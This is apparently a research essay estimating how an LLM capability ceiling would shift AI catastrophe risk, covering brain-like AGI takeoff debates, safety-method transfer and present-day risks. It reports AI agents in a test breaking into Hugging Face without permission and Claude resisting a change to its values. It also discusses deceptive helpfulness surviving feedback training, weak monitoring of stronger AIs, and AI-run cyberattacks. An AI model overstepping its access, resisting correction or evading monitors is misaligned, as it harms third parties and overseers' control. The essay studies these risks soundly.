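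The reduction could also be larger, because all six premises have to come true by the end date. If the AI arrives late, less time is left for the other premises. If a catastrophe took ten years to unfold, the AI would have to be feasible by 2060, which lowers the 82% to 78%. For a forecast ending in 2036, the same ten years would leave almost no time for a catastrophe, with or without a ceiling.

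Carlsmith says his numbers are for 2070 and would be higher for later dates. Growiec and Prettner report two estimates for 2100. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI, and Ord's 2020 book gives about one in six, with 10 points from AI. A ceiling would reduce these estimates by a smaller share than it would reduce an estimate that ends in 2036, so quoting estimates with different end dates side by side can hide how much each depends on the current approach.

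### How much more dangerous a later system would have to be

So far, the calculations have assumed that AI built with a different approach would be as dangerous as AI built with the current one. Let $a_0$ be the chance that transformative AI arrives by the end date without a ceiling, and $a_1$ the chance with one. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the corresponding probabilities of catastrophe by that date once it has arrived. The ceiling leaves the total risk unchanged if

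$$\frac{r_1}{r_0}=\frac{a_0}{a_1}$$

In the illustrative case where a ceiling cuts the chance of arrival by 2036 from 80% to 47%, the later system would have to be about 1.7 times as dangerous for the risk of catastrophe by 2036 to stay the same. If the current approach would end in catastrophe 10% of the time, its replacement would have to do so about 17% of the time. If the replacement's rate were lower than that, the ceiling would reduce the risk by 2036.

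The break-even figure depends on the end date. The table again assumes one missing advance as big as the transformer. The 95% and 100% figures are assumptions.

| End date | Arrival without a ceiling | Arrival with a ceiling | Fall in risk if both are equally dangerous | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 18% | 55% | 2.2 |
| 2036 | 80% | 47% | 41% | 1.7 |
| 2070 | 95% | 82% | 13% | 1.15 |
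| 3026 | 100% | 99% | 1% | 1.01 |

Over a thousand years, a ceiling would increase the overall probability of catastrophe if the replacement architecture were even slightly more dangerous. If the last comparable advance was 40 years ago, the ratio rises to 4.8 for 2036 and 1.9 for 2070, because a longer search removes more of the risk.

An uncertain ceiling lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe less than a certain one does. If the chance of a ceiling is 50%, the probability of arrival by 2036 is 64%, so the risk falls by about a fifth. The break-even ratio is still 1.7, because a replacement matters only if there is a ceiling.

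The most pessimistic forecasters have the clearest reason to hope for a ceiling, at least for the next decade, because for them there is no break-even point in 2036. If the current approach would end in catastrophe more than 59% of the time, no replacement can be 1.7 times as dangerous, since its probability of catastrophe would have to exceed 100%. Growiec and Prettner list an estimate of 70% for Kokotajlo and over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Suppose that 70% is the risk once transformative AI arrives. Without a ceiling, the risk by 2036 is 56%. With one, it is at most 47%, even if the replacement is certain to cause a catastrophe.

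Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe from the current approach at 5% would need to know whether the probability from a replacement was above or below 8.5%. No existing evidence could establish that.

### Objections to multiplying the steps

Carlsmith, like Cappelen and colleagues, estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the multiplication rule then needs no assumption of independence. People often object that the steps depend on one another, which would be a serious problem if the forecasters had estimated each step separately.

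Dependence between the estimates does matter when someone changes one and keeps the rest. The new 12% for the alignment fan is right only if learning of a plateau wouldn't change the estimates for alignment and oversight in the futures where powerful AI still arrives. It would be too high if the plateau mostly removed futures in which such AI arrives suddenly, because the remaining futures would be safer on average. It would be too low if the AI that still arrived were unusually hard to control.

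*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that a calculation for one path to disaster leaves out all the others, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power without any single catastrophe. Their probability has to be added unless the forecaster assumes it is zero. If those other paths add one percentage point and a plateau doesn't affect them, the alignment fan's estimate falls from 22.6% to 13%.

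Even with the right formula, people may estimate the probabilities badly. Carlsmith accepts that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier premises being true, so forecasters may give the later ones probabilities that are too low. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If no premise gets more than 80%, the product can't exceed about 26% with six premises, or about 51% with three. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound.

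Carlsmith replied that estimating the conclusion directly, or in very few steps, can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gave about 5% again. As he admits, this is a weak test because he was already used to the longer version. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% sure there will be no such disaster by 2070, which "seems like an awful lot of confidence".

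In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, Lifland objects that Carlsmith's breakdown is framed around avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He thinks this biases risk estimates downwards. It also makes a temporary ceiling look better than it is, because the breakdown counts having no dangerous AI by 2070 as success, when on Lifland's framing it only means that humanity hasn't had to deal with the problem yet.

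The numbers can also look far more precise than they are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the risk and no historical record to check estimates against. Carlsmith's low and high values for his premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Cappelen and colleagues' most optimistic forecaster gives each layer a 90% chance of working and gets a total of 0.01%. The pessimist's total is 6,561 times as high. According to Growiec and Prettner, nobody seems to have asked experts for the separate probabilities in their formula.

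Agreement among estimates doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 LLMs from 33 developers answered a question from a large survey of AI researchers. The models' answers came to about 10%, while people's answers to such questions vary widely. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent.

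Imprecise risk estimates are less of a problem for working out how much difference a ceiling makes. In the illustrative case, a ceiling that is certain to exist reduces the risk through 2036 by 41%, whether the starting estimate is 1% or 40%. That is a reduction of 0.4 percentage points in the first case and 16 in the second, and the reduction in points is what matters for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. But two people who disagree about the level of risk can still agree on the percentage reduction. They mainly need to agree on how soon a replacement would arrive, and there is at least some history to base that on.

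### Whether any step has evidence behind it

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) rejects the whole chain. He argues that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in an AI acting on its own, or misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to fix. He notes that people made every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after one or two rounds. He answers the objection that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence by arguing that such a long absence should make people more sceptical.

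The absence of clear signs should lower the estimate in principle, but the size of the change depends on how likely those signs were to appear by now. Suppose someone gives the chain of argument a 20% chance of being right. If a correct chain had a 50% chance of producing clear signs by November 2025, their absence lowers the 20% to 11%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls to 18%. The 10% figure seems closer, because for most of the sixty years before that date no machine could have done any AI research at all. The absence of misalignment lethal enough to end humanity is also weak evidence, since the first clear case would be the catastrophe itself.

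There was some weaker evidence even then. Cappelen and colleagues cite a DeepMind list of almost 100 alignment failures, and Growiec and Prettner mention a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resisted a change to its values. None of this was lethal, and El Louadi would class it as ordinary engineering trouble. He also claims that standard techniques have reduced serious failures by orders of magnitude. Support for the first link has grown since he wrote. METR concluded in November 2026 that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though that is still far from an AI improving itself without people.

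*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a more precise objection. The worry about power-seeking depends on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all seek it. The paper argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, which the leading defences, including several mathematical theorems, don't establish. The claim could still be true, and Carlsmith gave his third premise only 40% to begin with. But someone persuaded by the objection might halve that to 20%, which would lower Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 2.6%. None of the three versions of a certain ceiling reduced the 2070 estimate by as much.

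## Whether a later, different system would be safer or more dangerous

Steven Byrnes expects LLMs to fall short of transformative AI, and he wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that he would be a little less concerned about catastrophe if he thought they were enough. A limit on LLMs would give humanity more time, but he expects the different system that followed to be much harder to control. If the added danger were great enough, it would outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

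He gives his reasons in two essays from June 2025, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*. "Foom" is slang for AI going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or months. The term was already in use in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether AI could improve itself that quickly.

The replacement Byrnes has in mind is brain-like AGI, which would use the same learning methods as the human brain without copying any actual brain. He classes it as reinforcement learning with a world model, where the system judges each plan by a learned estimate of the reward it will bring. He thinks its safety problems would resemble those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without being told the rules, more than those of an LLM. Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to both essays, thinks brain-like AGI is less than 50% likely even if the next approach is very different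 from LLMs. Byrnes's argument therefore covers only some of the possible replacements.

### How much computing power it would need

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train a brain-like system to human level from scratch. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the computation used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², about a thirtieth of what Chinchilla took. That much computation would cost roughly $13,000 at 2025 prices. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, for a couple of weeks. This roughly matches his estimate of the computation, which would take ten H100s about 23 days at their theoretical maximum speed.

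The estimate is based on the human brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what human-level AI would need. But that bound assumes a very good algorithm, and the first version that works may need far more computation. Greenblatt expects a stage at which AI needs 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime takes around 3 × 10²³ operations, that would be 3 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of about $200 million. He thinks someone with a large cluster would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

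Whether training costs $13,000 or $200 million largely determines who could build the system. At the lower price, Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Running it would also take little computing power, so existing chips might support hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. That weakens the common reassurance that AI would need people to run power stations and chip factories for decades.

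### A sudden jump or a gradual climb

Byrnes expects that once the new approach does anything impressive, superintelligence will take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in AI 2027. Fifteen researchers would do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for the length of takeoff. At the lower limit, a single training run would go from the first impressive results to superintelligence. This wouldn't require AI to improve itself, because people would already have worked out the hard part.

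One premise is that intelligence has a fairly simple core. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the brain fit in a small genome. Humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Greenblatt answers that a simple core can still take years to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet getting from the early versions to today's took a lot of research.

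Byrnes's other premise is that the new system would learn from scratch, whereas LLMs get much of their ability quickly by copying what people wrote. It would have to master language and reasoning before it could do anything LLMs can't. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would stop it from becoming superintelligent but wouldn't have stopped it earlier. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to become far better than any human.

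Greenblatt uses the same program to argue that improvement would be slower. He estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raised AlphaZero's skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI around the level of top experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same gain would take about 38,000 times as much computation. Kwa's model starts with effective compute growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, a 30-fold increase takes 16 months and a 38,000-fold increase about four years.

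A long delay could make this climb faster, though, because developers could move a replacement from a small cluster into the data centres built for LLMs and give it a hundred times as much computation. Greenblatt accepts that such scaling could be quick.

Other readers disagreed about whether partial versions would be useful. One argued that evolution works by small improvements, so the brain's method must consist of parts that each help on their own. If there were 20 such parts, researchers might have a weak AGI after finding a few and need years to find the rest. Another replied that researchers copying the brain wouldn't necessarily find the parts in the order evolution did, and the last part they found might be the one all the others need in order to work.

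A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* takes a position between these two, expecting software alone to improve AI by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before slow, expensive hardware changes become necessary. The commenter worries about a 100-fold improvement over 6 to 12 months, which is far slower than a jump within days but would still leave governments very little time.

The system's capabilities seem more likely to climb over a year or more than to jump within weeks. Byrnes's argument for a jump assumes that the system needs little computing power, that its core is simple and that partial versions are unimpressive. If early versions need large clusters, a big company will probably build them, and if they are useful, it will sell them or add them to LLMs, which would give the public some warning. Byrnes argues that the developers might never release a weaker version, because their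 small computing bills would leave them little need for early revenue and their engineers could make faster progress by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

### Learning from rewards instead of people

Byrnes's main reason for expecting a more dangerous system is that LLMs get most of their behaviour from people. He illustrates this with somewhat made-up probabilities that a model writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

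| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% |

On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95% of the total improvement. This scale makes pretraining look especially important, because most of the distance from 10⁻⁵⁰ is learning to write sensible mathematics at all. A user would care much more about the rise from 1% to 30%. Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning since then, though Byrnes argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) that imitation still supplies most of LLMs' abilities.

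A model that copies people also picks up some of their habits. Helpful behaviour in human writing usually isn't the first step of a plot, so a model that imitates it will mostly stay helpful when circumstances change. A brain-like system wouldn't copy behaviour automatically. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that he wanted ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it, but it would join the queue only if it wanted ice cream itself. Similarly, it could understand kindness without wanting to be kind. People usually care about fitting in, and Byrnes thinks this makes it hard for them to imagine an intelligent being that doesn't.

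The system's goals would come from its reward function, the part of the program that scores what it does. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a reward function that would stop a powerful system from trying to kill everyone. Punishing bad behaviour teaches a system either not to do bad things or not to get caught, and he expects it to learn the second. A system that plans well could also find ways to earn reward that its designers never considered.

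The best objection is that developers would keep using imitation. Greenblatt thinks nearly any approach can combine it with reinforcement learning, and a new system might use an LLM as one of its parts. Byrnes thinks copying would interfere with learning. A student who repeated whatever her teacher said in the same context would lose the chance to say "huh?" and work out what it meant. He accepts that predicting the teacher's words is useful, but that doesn't make the student want to say them. Greenblatt replies that human data would make progress more gradual whether people call its use imitation or prediction. He may be right about takeoff, but his reply doesn't address Byrnes's point about motives, since a system can predict people very well without sharing their values.

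Byrnes also has some reasons for hope. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, by giving people drives such as hunger, whereas programmers would write an AI's reward function themselves. He thinks the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, so a workable reward function probably exists. A superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves. One reader objected that an AI that merely disliked killing might not pass that dislike on to the AIs it built.

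The comparison with LLMs also depends on how LLMs change. Byrnes thinks that if LLMs did reach AGI, they would probably get there through much more reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would remove most of what makes today's models fairly safe. A different system might then be hardly more dangerous than the LLMs it replaced, because both would be very dangerous.

### What more time would buy

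Byrnes still wants AGI to arrive later, because he thinks safety research is making slow but steady progress. A delay would help most if researchers used it to study the kind of system that eventually arrives, but few do so now. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence, and he once scrolled past 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety research, before finding one that didn't depend on LLMs. If only 5% of the work concerned the eventual replacement, a ten-year delay would yield about as much directly relevant research as the whole field, at its present size, could do in six months. More researchers would presumably switch topics if LLMs visibly stalled, and they could start before the new system exists, which is why Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts.

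Institutions would benefit more reliably. Companies and governments could use the years with weaker systems to practise reporting accidents, protecting model files from theft and giving outside inspectors access, most of which doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. But if LLMs had behaved well for a decade, it would be hard to convince people that a new and friendly-looking system was dangerous.

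LLMs below the ceiling might also help with safety research. Byrnes thinks they are trustworthy enough but not capable enough to make a huge difference, and he groups them with programming tools such as PyTorch. This seems to underrate them, given METR's evidence of faster research at Anthropic. His view is more plausible for work that requires judgment, such as anticipating how an unfamiliar system might fail. He doesn't expect the system that replaces LLMs to help in time either. He thinks that by the time it was good enough to contribute to safety research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it.

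### How much safety work would carry over

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Greenblatt said that interpretability, training on human feedback and control methods should transfer easily, because the new system would still use machine learning. Byrnes replied that machine learning is a very broad category. How much transfers depends on the method.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. Their general tools should still work if transformers are replaced by another kind of neural network whose activity they can record, although findings about particular parts of transformers may not apply. A brain-like system might even be easier to inspect in one respect, because it would have a separate component for judging plans, where researchers could start looking for its goals. But it would keep learning while in use, so an accurate description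 of its goals in January might be wrong by June, and researchers would have to keep repeating the inspection.

Of the safety advantages of today's models, readable reasoning looks the least likely to carry over to a different system. Developers can check these models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception, though it may not show everything. A system like MuZero plans with internal states that don't correspond to sentences. If a later system planned this way and used an LLM only to talk to people, developers could read its explanations but not its planning. They could keep the planning in words, but the system would be less capable if planning without words worked better.

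Training on human feedback is the clearest case, because the mathematics shows what it depends on. In a common version, a pretrained model gives each answer $y$ a probability $\pi_0(y)$, people's judgments supply a score $r(y)$, and a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the original. The best possible result is

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 20% of the original model's answers are helpful and score 1, the rest score 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of a helpful answer by about 55, which raises the share of helpful answers to 93%. This works only because the original model had already learned to give some helpful answers by imitation. If a system starts from random behaviour and has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of a good answer, multiplying that by 55 still leaves it negligible. The penalty would have to be almost 30 times weaker to give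 the good answer an even chance, and trial and error would never find the answer in the first place.

A weak penalty gives the system more freedom to exploit mistakes in the scores. An LLM pushed too hard to raise its score tends to produce nonsense, but Byrnes expects a better learner to produce competent plans for getting a high score in ways nobody intended. The formula also can't distinguish sincere from pretended helpfulness, because human judges give both the same score. If the original model is sincerely helpful 60% of the time and, 2% of the time, helpful only until it sees an opportunity to act otherwise, training multiplies both percentages by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 30 to 1. A system without human habits doesn't start with such a favourable ratio.

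Control methods, which assume that an AI may be hostile and try to limit the damage, should transfer better because they don't depend on the AI's goals. But many of them still need a weaker, trusted AI to check a stronger one. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months building a company. A weaker AI couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it had learned, so checking 0.1% of the decisions would take nearly as much work as checking all of them. This argument is probably too pessimistic about plainly forbidden actions, such as the AI copying itself to another computer, but the problem is serious for judging strategy.

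Safety work would therefore carry over much better to an LLM with something added than to a system that learned from scratch.

### Pauses, compute rules and pacing

A ceiling could also change which policies help. In 2023 Byrnes thought a proposed pause on giant training runs would probably help if transformative AI came from LLMs or something close to them, but would probably backfire if it came from something very different. In the second case, better algorithms would bring transformative AI closer, and he suspects that people who can't train larger models put more effort into improving algorithms.

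A simple calculation shows when a pause would backfire. Suppose it lasts $d$ years, the chance that LLMs have a ceiling is $c$, and during the pause the search for a replacement runs $k$ times as fast as usual. If LLMs are enough, the pause delays transformative AI by $d$ years. If they aren't, it brings the replacement forward by $(k-1)d$ years. On average, it buys time when

$$(1-c)\,d>c\,(k-1)\,d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c<\frac{1}{k}$$

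If $c$ is 25%, the low end of the earlier range for a ceiling below AGI, a pause helps as long as the search becomes no more than 4 times as fast. At the high end, 60%, the limit is 1.7 times. If each year of delay matters twice as much for the more dangerous replacement, these limits fall to 2.5 and 1.3. The calculation assumes that LLM developers resume exactly where they stopped. A pause would help less if they bought more chips in the meantime and caught up quickly.

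Nobody has measured $k$, and Byrnes says he isn't very confident that it is above 1. By one estimate, final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so moving all of that to experiments would increase the compute for experiments by only 11%. Moving researchers to other projects would probably matter more, but many of them would look for better ways to use LLMs rather than for replacements. A reader of the plateau-ist essay also pointed out that better LLMs speed up coding and research in general, so a pause might slow the search for a replacement. This objection has become stronger since 2023. A pause therefore seems unlikely to double the speed of the search, and for most people who are unsure whether there is a ceiling, a well-enforced pause would still gain time on average.

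Compute thresholds, which trigger extra rules for models trained with more than a set number of operations, have a more obvious gap. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Byrnes's replacement would use one five-hundredth of that, so the threshold would miss it. Greenblatt's early version would use 30 times the threshold, so the rule would cover it at first. If algorithms then became three times as efficient each year, an equally capable system would fall below the threshold after about three years, or after 18 months if they became ten times as efficient each year. A threshold could still provide useful early warning even if it couldn't control the technology for long, and regulators could add tests of what a system can do.

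The 2026 proposals to pace AI development raise the same problem. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating US companies in August, followed in November by one for verified disclosure of how computing power is allocated and another for pacing AI by reallocating it. Rules of this kind would apply to the right organisations if LLMs are enough, or if only a large company could develop a replacement, but they would miss a small group that could develop one with ten chips. If LLMs do have a ceiling, the effect of reallocation would also depend on where the computing power went. Using it to serve customers or study safety wouldn't speed up the search for a replacement, but unrestricted experiments on new algorithms might.

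Byrnes would prefer AI researchers to stop publishing ideas that bring transformative AI closer, as SpaceX and most other private companies do with their research. He doesn't expect this to delay transformative AI much. He also considers legal restrictions on small experiments and online papers hopeless, and notes that when the United States restricted exports of an algorithm, it spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. Secrecy would also have a drawback, because outsiders can't assess the risks of a system they don't know about.

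Campaigns against LLMs could help the researchers trying to replace them, even if the replacements are more dangerous. Byrnes says these researchers already describe their work as more controllable, robust or interpretable, so they can present themselves as allies of anyone who dislikes LLMs. Some of their claims could be true, and he thinks they are mostly sincere, but a regulator would still need evidence that a new design was safer before giving it lighter rules.

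### What would raise or lower the danger

The danger of a replacement depends both on its design and on how much useful preparation people do before it arrives. Let $m$ be how many times as dangerous it would be as an LLM-based system without any extra preparation. Suppose a year of safety work that transfers fully cuts the remaining risk by 5%, and only a share $\tau$ of the work transfers. After a ten-year delay, the ratio between the two risks is

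$$\frac{r_1}{r_0}=m\,(1-0.05\,\tau)^{10}$$

The 5% is an illustration, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

| How dangerous the design is ($m$) | All safety work transfers | Half transfers | A tenth transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous (1) | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Twice as dangerous (2) | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.90 |
| Three times as dangerous (3) | 1.80 | 2.33 | 2.85 |

If a later design were as dangerous as the current one, ten years of preparation would lower the conditional risk even if little of the work transferred. But preparation wouldn't fully offset the added danger of a design twice as dangerous, even if all of the work transferred.

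A later system would be more dangerous if it were cheap to train, because more groups could build it and fewer rules would apply to them. It would also be more dangerous if a large stock of chips already existed when the better algorithm was found, because takeoff would be shorter. If the system kept learning in use, developers would learn less from pre-release tests about what it would do later. The danger would be lower if early versions were expensive, plainly imperfect and widely used, since people could study their failures before stronger versions arrived. It would also be lower if researchers first worked out how to write a safe reward function.

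The most important assumption is probably how much of the replacement's behaviour still comes from imitating people. If most of it does, the system will probably keep some human habits and respond to human feedback, and developers may be able to keep its reasoning in words. If very little does, Byrnes's argument becomes much stronger, even if takeoff is slower than he expects.

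## Risks from systems that stay below the ceiling

If AI progress had stopped in late 2026, many of the harms people worry about would still be possible, because existing systems can already cause them. Most sceptics have a higher ceiling in mind, so this one is a useful test of how much risk depends on further progress. The table starts with the risks that need the least further capability.

| Risk | Within reach in late 2026 | What would need better AI |
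|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Beating expert persuaders in text conversations | Lasting changes of mind, if any AI can produce them |
| Cyberattack | Taking over a fairly secure simulated network without human help | Reliably beating targets with good security teams |
| Unauthorized action by agents | Breaking into outside systems during a test | Holding out for long once people try to stop it |
| Job loss | Replacing some software and office work that is easy to check | Replacing most work that depends on judgment |
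| Concentration of power | Cheap propaganda, surveillance and obedient labour for whoever controls the systems | Running a state or an army with very few people |
| Biological misuse | Unclear | Guiding a novice through a whole project |
| Takeover by AI | Probably nothing close to it | Long-term strategy against human resistance |

### Attacks on computer networks

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with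 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

A 30% success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would give them a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But The Last Ones was an easy target because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. A real security team might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

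AISI published a harder test on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Zero Energy network has much stronger security, and its builders didn't plant a way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

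AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automatic protection but no person or AI responding to alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

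A "hardened" system is one set up to resist attack, though security professionals don't all use the term the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but not in fully hardened ones. OpenAI nevertheless put Astra at the "Critical" level in its *Path to Astra*, a level that a model can reach by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. If progress stopped here, the best-defended organisations would probably stay fairly safe from attacks that AI runs alone, but most organisations aren't that well defended.

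Attackers are already using AI against governments. The Associated Press's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reports that some of the EU's digital tools were still offline in mid-November. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source program in which an LLM runs most of the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). On 25 November, Canada discovered a breach of its export permit system. PTI's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister also blamed AI tools for an attack on the welfare and pensions department.

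The public accounts mostly describe outages, and Canada hasn't said whether the attackers took any information. Canadian officials say that many of the techniques are well known and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. Attacks of this kind don't depend on further improvements in AI models.

### Agents acting without permission

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says it did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

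METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. There is little sign that they sought lasting power, so the incident is weak evidence about takeover. It is much better evidence about accidents, because it required only a narrow goal, good hacking skills and poor containment. Existing systems already have such goals and skills, and companies will keep making mistakes with containment. A ceiling would mostly limit how well such agents could resist or hide once people were looking for them.

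### Persuasion that mostly wears off

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters practised for about eight hours with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them, AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

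AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than the debaters were. Conversations with more factual claims changed minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The fundraisers were paid £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation, while the AI's side of a conversation costs pennies.

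The effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after four and a half months. AI persuasion is therefore most worrying when someone acts soon after the conversation, such as by voting the next week or paying a fraudster. The participants were also paid to take part. Getting a stranger to chat about politics for 14 minutes is hard, and a better model wouldn't obviously make it easier. All the models in the study predate GPT-6 Astra, so a ceiling at the late-2026 level wouldn't remove any of this persuasive ability.

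### A trial in a biology laboratory

It is harder to tell whether systems below the ceiling increase the risk of biological misuse, because the best experiment is out of date and was too small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading LLMs without safety filters. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), which is not a statistically significant difference. In the LLM group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.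 Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a doubling.

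No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make real misuse harder.

### Why risk can keep growing after capability stops

For deliberate misuse, a rough estimate of the harm expected in a year is

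$$H = N\,a\,p\,d$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the attempts each one makes, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the damage from a success. A ceiling limits how much better models can raise $p$ and $d$. It doesn't limit $N$ or $a$.

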